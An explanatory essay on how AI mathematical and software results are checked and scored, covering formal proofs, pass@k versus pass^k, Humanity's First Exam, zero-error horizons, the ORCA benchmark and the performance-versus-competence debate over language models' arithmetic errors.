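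People tend to notice a mistake that makes a statement false, because they can't prove the statement. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows zeros, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof of it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. If someone stated the theorem only for fourth powers, Lean would accept a proof of that case, which Fermat himself could prove.

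OpenAI's batch had a milder problem. For around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

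Not every theorem's statement is as easy to read as the Riemann hypothesis. In Axiom Math's machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines. According to the Xena post, its writer hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups by hand.

A correct proof of the right statement may also leave mathematicians without an explanation. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. The machine checks had already succeeded by 22 November, but the guide's draft of that date, which was 265 pages long, still relied on thirteen assumptions that it stated in ordinary mathematical terms without proving them.

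### Proofs about software

The same method works for programs if someone can say precisely what the program should do. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs had previously taken experts years and were impractical for most projects.

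A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), describes the technique. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Claude's system turned each test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes can cause a crash. Claude then had to prove the statement in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The proofs totaled about 180 million lines. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or more than 30 for each instruction.

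A proof has to cover every input, so trying to write one can uncover bugs that years of fuzz testing missed. Claude found hundreds of such bugs and prepared fixes for them. One, in the XML-parsing library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

These proofs cover only crashes and memory errors, and a program can avoid both and still give wrong answers. The median function at the start of this section returns 3 instead of 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 without crashing, so a proof of memory safety would not reveal the error. The proofs also apply only to code compiled for RISC-V processors.

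A stronger guarantee requires a stronger specification, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a proof checker would correctly accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

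For one component, the zlib compression code in Linux, Claude went beyond proving the absence of crashes and proved that the code conforms to the published standard for its data format. Such a proof needs a precise standard, which most software doesn't have. Maintainers also want some things that don't concern the program's behaviour. For example, the two ways of printing a warning in the FrontierCode task produce identical output, so a proof about the output would apply equally to both.

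## How scoring rules turn the same errors into different results

After marking each answer right or wrong, a tester has to combine the marks into a score. Unlike a calculator, a language model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so its score depends on how many times the tester asks and which answers count.

### At least once, or every time

Suppose a model has a 97 percent chance of answering a question correctly, and a tester asks it four times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all four answers are wrong is 0.03⁴, or less than one in a million, so the chance of at least one right answer is above 99.999 percent. The chance that all four are right is 0.97⁴, or about 88.5 percent.

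Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all of them. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | At least 1 of 4 right | All 4 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
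| 97% | 99.9999% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| 99% | 99.999999% | 96.1% | 85.1% |

If a model answers correctly 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it scores 99.99% on pass@4, which requires only one correct answer in four attempts, but it fails more than 80% of the time when it must give 16 correct answers in a row.

Which score is more useful depends on whether anything checks the answers. A mathematician with a proof checker can throw away the failed attempts, so pass@k is close to what matters. For a company that lets a model fill in customs forms and never looks at them, pass^k is closer.

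The formulas assume that a model is equally likely to get every question wrong. A model that always answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and always gets the other three wrong scores 97 percent on a single attempt, on pass@4 and on pass^4. If it instead always gets 90 questions right and has a 70 percent chance on each of the other ten, it also averages 97 percent on a single attempt, but its pass@4 is 99.9 percent and its pass^4 is 92.4 percent. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when every question has the same chance of error, because the average of *p*ᵏ over the questions can't be smaller than the *k*th power of the average *p*. The gap between pass@k and pass^k therefore gives some information about how a model's mistakes are spread across questions.

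### Sixteen right answers in a row

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, applies both kinds of score to elementary questions. It contains 544 prompts in 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. In one public example, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

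A model passes a family on the strictest measure, family pass^4, only if it gives 16 correct answers, four for each of the four prompts. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives this rule and says the models answered each prompt six times without web search or code. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), a Swedish article that draws on the news site The Decoder, also mentions 16 answers in a row. The best score, 92.4 percent, doesn't correspond to a whole number of families out of 136, so the testers presumably averaged over different choices of four attempts from the six.

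Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96 to 98 percent of single answers right and reached 100 percent on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8 percent, with scores from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. The gap between the two family scores was larger for weaker models. Among twelve representative models, family pass^4 ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent. Family pass@4 ranged only from 98.5 to 100 percent, so on that score alone the weakest of these models would seem nearly equal to the strongest.

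The strict scores are lower than the single-attempt scores, but much higher than they would be if errors were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, got 97.8 percent of single answers right. With independent errors, it would get 16 answers in a row right 70 percent of the time, but its strict score was 92.4 percent.

Astra's mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. On average, 2.2 percent of its answers are wrong, or 0.35 in a set of 16, but only 7.6 percent of the sets contain a mistake. Those sets must therefore average 4.6 mistakes each, whereas independent errors would give about 1.2. The carrying mistakes that Bie and colleagues studied, by contrast, behaved largely as if they were independent. Astra seems to handle most kinds of easy question almost flawlessly and to have trouble with a few kinds. Asking again will help less with those few than the formula for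 pass@k suggests.

The perfect family pass@4 scores suggest that the leading models lack consistency more than capability, but lucky guesses can also raise these scores because some of the exam's questions have few plausible answers. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and the answer is 4. A model with a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly would be right at least once in four attempts 59 percent of the time, and in 16 attempts 97 percent of the time. Pass@k is better evidence of capability for a twenty-digit sum, because the answer is almost impossible to guess.

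### An exam with very little arithmetic

Errors in visual perception account for 73 percent of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31 percent of all wrong answers and miscounted objects in another 23 percent. Of the 544 prompts, 316 (58 percent) include pictures, so models must have gotten these wrong at least about twice as often as the others. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols.

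Three of the 136 families test general arithmetic, with 12 prompts in total. A model that failed all three and passed everything else would still score 97.8 percent. Some other text families, such as those on following symbolic rules, are closer to arithmetic than reading pictures is. The exam is good evidence that leading models are unreliable at reading pictures, but its total score shows almost nothing about their arithmetic.

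Press coverage can give a different impression. A week after the first article, Rojas's *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026) opened with a chatbot answering a simple arithmetic question a hundred times, and put "grade school arithmetic" first in its list of the exam's contents. It also reported that about one in thirteen easy questions trips up the best model on repeated tries. That figure is the share of families that Astra failed, and a family fails if any of its 16 answers is wrong. About one in 45 of Astra's individual answers was wrong.

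### Questions chosen because models failed them

Kelly and colleagues started from social-media posts that showed models making elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions. They tried each candidate seed question four times on each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two versions of Google's Gemini 3.1. They kept a seed only if at least one answer was wrong. A seed also needed "shock value", meaning that a failure on it would look absurd for such a capable system.

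The exam therefore measures how models do on easy questions that recent models had already failed. Suppose a model always gets 98 of 100 easy questions right and gets each of the other two right half the time. Its accuracy is 99 percent. If the panel has the same weaknesses, its 20 attempts at each question will almost certainly expose those two and no others. The model would average 50 percent on an exam made up of those two questions.

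The effect would be much smaller if mistakes were random. If every model had a 1 percent chance of getting any easy question wrong, the 20 attempts would pick out about 18 percent of the questions by chance, and models would then get 99 percent of those right on the exam. But Astra's mistakes are bunched, and later models may inherit weaknesses from the panel's models, so the selection has probably lowered the scores considerably compared with a random sample of easy questions. It may also affect the ranking. Only one of the five panel models came from OpenAI, so the process had fewer chances to pick up weaknesses peculiar to OpenAI's models, which took the top two places.

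Selecting questions this way is reasonable for an exam meant to find faults. The leading models might all score close to 100 percent on a random sample of easy questions, which wouldn't show where they fail. But the score doesn't measure how often a model gets everyday requests wrong. DeepMind is also running a public competition for everyday questions that current models fail, and Rojas expects the winning entries to shape later versions of the exam. If they do, scores may stay well below 100 percent however much the models improve.

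Kelly and colleagues chose questions that people could answer. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had to answer a seed correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt. Astra averaged 97.8 percent. So the best model still beats the average rater on a single attempt, even though the exam was built from questions that people pass and models fail. If the raters' mistakes were independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right about 21 percent of the time. The real figure would be higher because their mistakes are presumably bunched too, but perfect consistency is clearly a demanding standard for people as well.

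### Counting up to the first mistake

Most scores depend on how many questions a model gets right. The zero-error horizon, which Sato proposed for language models in January 2026, depends only on where it makes its first mistake. The tester fixes the model, the wording of the question and a measure of size. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers. Let *T*ₙ be the set of all problems up to size *n*, and let *C* be the set of problems that the model gets right when it always writes its most probable token. The horizon is the largest *n* for which every problem in *T*ₙ belongs to *C*:

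ZEH = max{*n* | *T*ₙ ⊆ *C*}

GPT-5.2's horizon for multiplication was 126, because its first wrong product was 127 × 82. Its horizon was only 4 for parity, the question of whether a string of binary digits contains an even or odd number of 1s. It was right about all 30 strings of up to four digits, but answered that 11000, which contains two 1s, has an odd number. Its horizon for judging whether brackets balance was 10. It classified a string of 11 brackets as balanced, although an odd number of brackets can never balance.

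The instructions in these tests told the model to give only the answer. Sato found that GPT-5.2 also often misjudged strings of brackets in ChatGPT's web interface with reasoning switched on, so written working doesn't prevent every failure of this kind. Still, the paper's title, *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, is a stronger claim than a horizon can support, because the horizon would be 4 whether the model got one of the 32 five-digit binary strings wrong or all of them.

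The measure is most useful for distinguishing models with similar accuracy. Sato had Qwen2.5 models of several sizes multiply every pair of numbers from 1 to 99. The versions with 32 and 72 billion parameters both scored 98.6 percent, with 140 and 141 mistakes in 9,801 products. But the larger version's horizon was 42, while the smaller one's was 33 because it first failed on 34 × 29, answering 1006 instead of 986.

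If a model with 98.6 percent accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would have an even chance of getting all 49 products of numbers up to 7 right. Its chance of getting every product right up to 33 would be about one in five million. So both models must make most of their mistakes on larger numbers. Sato takes this as a sign that they calculate instead of recalling products they have seen, since gaps in memory would be more scattered. The wrong answers fit this view. In the largest model, 90 percent of them were off by a multiple of 10, up to 100, as can happen when someone makes a mistake in long multiplication. In the smallest model, 58 percent were.

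A horizon also doesn't depend on a range chosen by the tester. Suppose a company wants to replace the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with the 7-billion-parameter one. Both multiply numbers up to 20 without mistakes, but on numbers up to 99 the small model makes 668 mistakes, nearly five times as many as the large one. An advertiser could hide this difference by reporting only the first range. It would still show in the horizons, which are 22 for the small model and 42 for the large one.

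But a single slip determines the horizon. Sato gives the example of a model with a horizon of 100 and a slightly altered version that fails on one problem of size 10. The altered version's horizon is 9. Its accuracy on the 10,000 products up to 100 has fallen by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Sato considers this sensitivity an advantage in an alarm for safety-critical work, where missing a fault is worse than overreacting to one. It is a disadvantage for comparing models, as Sato's own results with five wordings of the same question show:

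| Wording of the question | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*\**b*= | 26 | 33 | 42 |
| Compute *a* x *b* | 41 | 46 | 40 |
| What is the product of *a* and *b*? | 41 | 33 | 40 |
| Evaluate: *a* \* *b* | 31 | 33 | 45 |
| *a* x *b* = ? | 43 | 33 | 43 |

The comparison between 33 and 42 comes from the top row. With "Compute", the 32-billion-parameter model leads 46 to 40. With the last wording, the 14-billion-parameter model has the same horizon as one five times its size. Sato suggests testing several wordings and using the lowest result, which gives 26, 33 and 40. That is a sensible way to choose a safe limit, but each model's score then depends on its worst answer to the wording it handles worst.

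Horizons for different tasks aren't comparable either, because the number of problems grows at different rates. There are *n*² products of numbers up to *n*, so if mistakes were random, a model that made a hundredth as many should have a multiplication horizon about ten times as long. The number of binary strings doubles with every extra digit, so the same improvement should add only about seven digits to the parity horizon. This is partly why GPT-5.2's horizon is only 4 for parity but 126 for multiplication.

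### When the answer key is wrong

All of these scores depend on a correct answer key. Suppose a test has 1,000 word problems and the key is wrong for 30 of them. A perfect model would score 97 percent, and a model that makes ten real mistakes would score about 96 percent. If people know the key is unreliable, they may attribute both models' lost points to it and never look at the ten real mistakes.

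Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found that wrong labels were pervasive in widely used tests and hid unreliable behaviour. They revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. The leading models of the time still failed at some simple tasks, including elementary word problems, and consistently struggled with certain types of problem. Correcting the answer key therefore removes false errors and makes the real ones harder to dismiss.

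A perfect model fails a question with a wrong answer key on every attempt, so its pass@4 and pass^4 both stay at 97 percent in the example above. The 30 mislabelled questions therefore look like its most consistent weaknesses. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the top five models got every family right at least once, so whole families with wrong keys can't explain their low family pass^4 scores.

Exact-match scoring can be too strict even when the answer key is correct. It gives no credit for a nearly correct number, which can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. A twenty-digit sum of whole numbers has one correct answer, but practical calculations often depend on rounding and on assumptions that the question leaves out, so a reasonable answer may not match the key.

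### A calculator company's exam

Omni Calculator, a company that makes specialised online calculators, created ORCA to test models on practical calculations. *The ORCA Benchmark*, by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, describes 500 questions from areas such as finance, health and physics. Each question corresponds to one of Omni's calculators, whose output is the answer key. An answer counts as correct only if it matches Omni's displayed result after rounding. If a model gave too few decimal places, the testers asked it once for more.

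Herambourg and colleagues tested five chatbots in October 2025, through the interfaces ordinary users see. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63 percent, Grok 4 62.8, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0, ChatGPT-5 49.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2. They left out the most trivial questions, so the scores don't represent everything people ask a chatbot to calculate. They conclude that language models can plan a calculation but can't yet compute reliably, and they recommend connecting models to dedicated calculating software. Omni has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

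One question is to calculate what $50,000 will grow to in 18 months at 5 percent a year, compounded weekly. The correct answer is $53,892.27. DeepSeek's answer, $53,890.45, was $1.82 (0.003 percent) too low and scored zero. A saver comparing two accounts could still use that answer, though a bank would have to reject it.

Herambourg and colleagues classified 34.7 percent of all errors as problems of precision or rounding. The five chatbots averaged 54 percent, and forgiving every one of these errors would raise the average to about 70 percent. Grok 4 would also overtake Gemini for first place, by roughly 77 to 74 percent, because rounding and precision made up 39.2 percent of its errors but only about 29 percent of Gemini's. Forgiving all of them would be too generous, since the category includes answers that are wrong in the third significant digit, but a rule that forgave only some could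 put either model first.

Herambourg and colleagues also published seven sample errors. These are six of them:

| Question | Omni's answer | Chatbot's answer | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings after 32 years at 7%, starting with $40,000 and adding $500 a month | $1,009,919.76 | $1,056,211.38 (Grok 4) | When the yearly interest on new deposits starts |
| Power lost in a resistor connected to seven parallel LEDs, with a current of 5 mA | 42 mW | 294 mW (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Whether 5 mA is the total or the current for each LED |
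| Adult weight of a six-week-old puppy that weighs 3 kg | 57.32 lb | 26.32 lb (DeepSeek) | Which rule of thumb to use |
| Body mass index of a woman of 180 lb and 5 ft 3 in | 31.9 | 31.8 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | The chatbot rounded 31.874 down |
| Area of a six-pointed star with sides of 5 cm | 129.9 cm² | 21.65 cm² (DeepSeek) | The chatbot used the wrong formula |
| Chance of matching five of six lottery balls from 76 | 1 in 520,521 | 1 in 401,397 (ChatGPT-5) | The chatbot miscalculated |

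The last three are plainly mistakes by the chatbots, but the answer to the savings question depends on the timing of the deposits. Omni calculated its answer as if the monthly payments were a single $6,000 deposit at the end of each year. Depositing the $6,000 at the start of each year instead gives $1,056,211.38, which matches Grok's answer to the cent. Monthly deposits of $500 would give a total between the two. Herambourg and colleagues blame Grok for getting the growth of the original $40,000 wrong by about $48, but that can't account for a difference of more than $46,000.

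Omni's reading of the LED question is probably more natural, though Claude's arithmetic is right if each LED draws 5 mA. The puppy question doesn't mention the breed, so no answer can be exact, and Omni itself gives a range of about 52 to 63 lb. In the seventh sample, ChatGPT-5 replied that it couldn't determine a metal's stress concentration factor from the question. That factor normally depends on the shape of a hole or notch, which the question doesn't describe, but the reply counted as a refusal.

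So in four of the seven samples, the mark depends at least partly on something the question left open. Herambourg and colleagues chose the samples as illustrations, so the proportion may well differ in the full set. Users might also expect a good assistant to state its assumptions or ask about them. But leaving an assumption unstated is a different fault from being unable to calculate, and the headline score combines the two.

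The results by subject also suggest that calculation is not the main obstacle. Gemini got 83 percent of the questions on mathematics and conversions right, but only 43 percent of those on physics. Physics questions can involve awkward numbers too, but they require more decisions about formulas and constants.

Omni repeated the test in early 2026 and gave the results to the technology news site The Register. The Daily Perspective's *AI Still Can't Add Up* (2026), an AI-written summary of The Register's report, lists scores of 72.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 60.2 for Grok 4.1, 55.2 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 54.0 for ChatGPT 5.2. Rounding errors fell from 34.7 to 25.8 percent of all errors, while calculation errors rose from 33.4 to 39.8 percent. The ORCA team concluded that models were getting better at making answers look right while their arithmetic stayed unreliable.

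Those percentages are shares of a total that had shrunk. As a share of all answers, calculation errors went from about 15 percent in the first round to about 16 percent in the second, which no longer included Claude. Rounding errors fell from about 16 to 10 percent. These figures support the claim that calculation hadn't improved on average, but they don't show that it had become much worse. On mathematics and conversions alone, Gemini's score rose from 83 to 93.2 percent.

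The team also asked the chatbots the same questions again. Gemini 3 Flash changed 46.1 percent of its wrong answers, ChatGPT 65.2 percent and DeepSeek 68.8 percent. The Daily Perspective takes the last figure to mean that DeepSeek will give a different wrong answer more than two times in three, but some of the new answers may have been right. If so, the chatbots would have scored higher on pass@2 than on a single attempt. An unchanged answer may be a persistent error, or it may reflect a consistent interpretation that differs from the answer key's. A model that always assumed deposits at the start of the year would answer $1,056,211.38 each time, and ORCA would mark it wrong.

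## When a wrong answer shows a missing ability

When a language model gets a sum wrong, the error is evidence that it lacks the ability to do the sum, but it isn't proof. A student who knows the material may likewise fail an exam out of nerves.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a given test, from competence, the underlying capacity to do the task. The distinction comes from linguistics. Chomsky (1965) wanted a theory of what speakers know about their language, so he described an ideal speaker who never runs out of memory, gets distracted or makes errors, whether "random or characteristic". Real speakers do all three. For example, most people lose track of a sentence like "The cat that the dog that the boy fed chased ran away", even though they know the rules for building it.

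The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should interpret machines' failures as carefully as psychologists interpret babies' failures. In psychologists' puppet shows, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on something, as if surprised. They apparently know that unsupported things fall. They still drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may be only because they have poor control of their hands.

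Correct answers can also mislead us about an ability. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines* describes Clever Hans, a German horse who answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was using small changes in the questioner's expression as cues to stop tapping.

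The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her group tested three reasoning models on puzzles that required them to work out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. When the models got the new grid right, they stated the intended rule only about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for people. When the grids came as images instead of text, the models sometimes stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid, for instance because they had misjudged its dimensions.

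### Three things that can hide an ability

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that people almost always use the distinction between competence and performance to question language models' successes, while taking their failures at face value. They define competence, without referring to human knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. An auxiliary factor is anything outside that capacity that lowers the score, and they describe three kinds.

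A model can have an ability and still give a wrong answer because the task also requires another skill. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has learned that "Every child has studied" is grammatical and "Every child have studied" isn't. The tester can ask the model which sentence is better, or check which one it gives the higher probability. Hu and Frank, whose experiments Millière and Rathkopf discuss, found that the second method often gives better results. The first method also requires the skill of answering questions about grammar, which a small model may lack even if it follows the grammar.

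People and models in a comparison can also face different demands. One study found that people beat language models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

A model can also fail because its computation is limited when it answers. If it has to answer at once, it may fail on a problem it can solve with a chain of thought. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the tester allows, without writing anything. It had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars. After a few repetitions its top answer was "jars", and after more it was "glow sticks", the correct answer.

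The remaining factor is interference between mechanisms inside the model. Researchers trained small networks to do addition on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. During training, a network could develop a general method and still get new sums wrong because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its accuracy on new sums improved only after further training removed the memorised answers.

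Millière and Rathkopf also warn against what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model can't really have an ability if it does the task differently from a person. In their example, a model with a general method for addition can add, however strange the method is, but a model that looks up every sum in a table can't, because it has nothing to apply to a new sum.

By this standard, a model's method of adding should be judged by whether it works for other numbers, not by its use of the circular number patterns that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. They tested only sums of numbers below 100, so their results don't show whether the method works beyond that range.

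### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Millière and Rathkopf use a dispute about letter puzzles as one example of how an auxiliary factor can matter. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most puzzles of this kind, and concluded that it could reason by analogy.

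Critics suspected that the puzzles were too similar to text in GPT-3's training data. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) therefore tested the same reasoning on new sequences by using a shuffled alphabet, which the prompt spelled out. For example, if the alphabet begins *q d m a w t h c k* and *q d m a* changes to *q d m w*, then *w t h c* should change to *w t h k*.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) did this more systematically in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, moving between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet or replacing the letters with symbols. Across all versions, including the normal alphabet, people got 75 percent of the simple puzzles right, GPT-3 49 percent and GPT-4 45 percent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with shuffled letters and even worse with symbols.

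In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the new puzzles require a model to find each letter's position in the alphabet, and that language models are bad at counting. They gave shuffled-alphabet puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to turn letters into position numbers, and did about as well as people.

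Webb and colleagues changed two things at once in this experiment. They told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, but let GPT-4 with code write out its reasoning first. The improvement could therefore have come from using code to count or from writing out the reasoning. They didn't test GPT-4 with written reasoning and no code, so they couldn't separate the two effects.

Some details support their explanation. In ten of the puzzles, the model had to extend a sequence with a letter two places further on. It used code to measure the gap in only one of them, and that was the only one it got right.

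GPT-4 with code got 50 of 120 puzzles wrong, including all 20 in which it had to repair a sequence with one wrong letter. Webb and colleagues point out that 23 of the 50 wrong answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting them. People make mistakes like that at a similar rate.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require counting. A solver can see that *k* comes after *c* in the alphabet above without knowing that *c* is the eighth letter. Lewis and Mitchell also checked that the models could identify neighbouring letters. GPT-4 almost always named the next letter correctly, even for letters that had moved, and it named the previous letter correctly 97 percent of the time. They also tried a prompt modelled on the instructions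 for people, with a worked example, but a shorter prompt gave better results.

Millière and Rathkopf are more sympathetic to the counting explanation. They argue that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take along the alphabet, but that this is easier for people, especially when they can look back at the letters. Their argument is reasonable for puzzles with a gap of two but weak for Lewis and Mitchell's simple puzzles, where the number of steps is one.

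Counting also doesn't easily explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They gave GPT-4 grids of digits with one cell missing. It filled the gap correctly 81 percent of the time when the last cell was missing, as in the original test, but only 48 percent of the time when the gap could be anywhere. People scored 72 and 77 percent on the same two versions. In a separate check, GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine possible positions.

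A defender of GPT-4 could suggest yet another auxiliary factor. When the missing cell comes last, the model only has to continue the text, as it learned to do in training. That may well be right, but the defender would be adding another explanation to excuse a new failure.

Webb and colleagues attribute the failure on analogies to trouble with counting rather than with analogy. Whether or not they are right, this defence doesn't apply when a model fails at counting or arithmetic itself. A question about the number of letters in a word, for example, tests counting directly.

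### The case for taking errors at face value

People can be fairly good at chess or at writing essays, but it is less clear that anyone can be fairly good at addition, because the schoolbook method gives the right answer for any two numbers. Someone who gets 90 percent of sums right must either make occasional mistakes in following that method or be using a different one. If they are using a different one, they have learned something that usually gives the same results as addition, rather than 90 percent of addition.

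Wen and colleagues' account of how a small model carries digits supports this argument. A person who forgets to carry has failed to follow a method that would have worked. If the model rounds a slightly noisy estimate, as they propose, its mistakes come from the method itself. The objection is that the method is inexact, not that it differs from ours, so it would be unfair to call it mechanistic chauvinism.

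The argument counts against any claim that such a model can add exactly without written working. It doesn't automatically apply when the same model writes out its working, because the model may then be following the schoolbook method and making mistakes in carrying it out.

Length raises a similar problem. The schoolbook method of addition is the same for three digits as for a hundred, so a child who can add three-digit numbers but not four-digit ones has learned something narrower than addition. Errors that grow with length may mean the same about a model, or they may come from occasional slips, which spoil more long sums than short ones for people as well as models. People also lose track of nested sentences after two or three levels, but linguists still credit them with the rule because they can work the sentences out with time and a pencil. A model deserves the same credit if it can get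 long sums right when given more room to work.

The most serious complaint is that auxiliary factors can excuse any failure. If a tester can always blame the format, the time allowed or some interfering mechanism, no result could ever show that a model lacks an ability. The phrase "ideal conditions" is also vague, because if those conditions can include installing the right program, any computer could add under them.

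Firestone gives two examples in which researchers made allowances and still found a real difference. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but they may simply lack the vocal tract for it. So researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

In the other example, nine networks that classify images did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned nothing measurable from a million. Firestone considers other likely explanations for the failure and finds that none applies. The networks chose between the same two answers as people, the images were very simple, and even ducklings and insects can do similar tasks.

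The complaint is therefore fair when nobody tests the excuse. An excuse is worth taking seriously if it names a particular factor and predicts that the model will succeed once the tester removes that factor. The remedy also mustn't supply the ability under test. A model that runs code to add two numbers does almost none of the addition itself, whereas one that runs code to find a letter's position still has to do most of the analogy, though Lewis and Mitchell would dispute even that.

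### Slips and bugs in children's arithmetic

Teachers face the same problem when they mark homework. In the 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton studied children's wrong answers in subtraction and found that many came from consistently following a faulty procedure, which they called a bug, rather than from carelessness. A common bug is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever number it belongs to. A child with this bug answers 216 to 352 − 168, instead of 184, but gets 358 − 142 = 216 right because no column requires borrowing.

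Two children can give the same wrong answer to a subtraction problem for different reasons. One knows how to borrow but forgot once, and will probably correct the slip on a second look. The other has a bug, a faulty rule for subtracting, and will leave the answer alone after checking that every column follows the rule.

Missing knowledge doesn't always produce consistent errors, though. Brown and Kurt VanLehn later proposed that many bugs begin when a child doesn't know how to do a step and improvises. The child may improvise differently the next time.

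Language models' carrying mistakes resemble both bugs and slips. They cluster in columns that add up to 9 or 10, so their location is as predictable as a bug's, but they come and go like slips. A child who had never learned to carry would also fail at columns that add up to 17. People reading a dial make a similar pattern of mistakes, mostly when the needle is close to a line.

Comparisons between models and humans should use people's actual performance. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Most accountants have gotten a sum wrong even though they can add, so one wrong sum doesn't prove that a model can't add.

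### Six tests for one wrong sum

Suppose a model is asked to add 31452706 and 42617398 and answers 73070104. The correct answer is 74070104. The model dropped the carry from the hundred-thousands column, where 4 + 6 makes 10.

It handled the other four carries correctly, so it has learned something about carrying. But the answer fits a bug as well as a slip. The model might have dropped one carry by accident, or it might always drop the carry when two digits make exactly 10 and nothing comes in from the right, which happens only once in this sum. A tester can do six things to find out more:

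| Test | Result that suggests a slip | Result that suggests a missing ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again 20 times, in new conversations | Mostly 74070104 | Wrong nearly every time |
| Let the model write out the columns | The sum comes out right | The same carry is missing from the working |
| Change the format | Accuracy stays about the same | The model succeeds only with the usual format |
| Try longer sums | Accuracy falls slowly, as a constant error rate predicts | Accuracy collapses beyond a certain length |
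| Collect many wrong answers | Most similar carries are right | The same kind of carry always fails, or the answers bear no relation to the sum |
| Look inside the network | It represents the right carry, but something else disturbs the answer | Nothing in it keeps track of carries |

Repeating a problem is informative only if the tester lets the model vary its answers. A model that always writes its most probable token will probably repeat 73070104 every time, whether it gave the wrong digit nearly all the probability or split it almost evenly between a 3 and a 4. Lewis and Mitchell used such a setting, so their results don't show how often a second attempt would have succeeded. If the model gives a different wrong answer each time, it may be improvising, like a child who doesn't know the next step.

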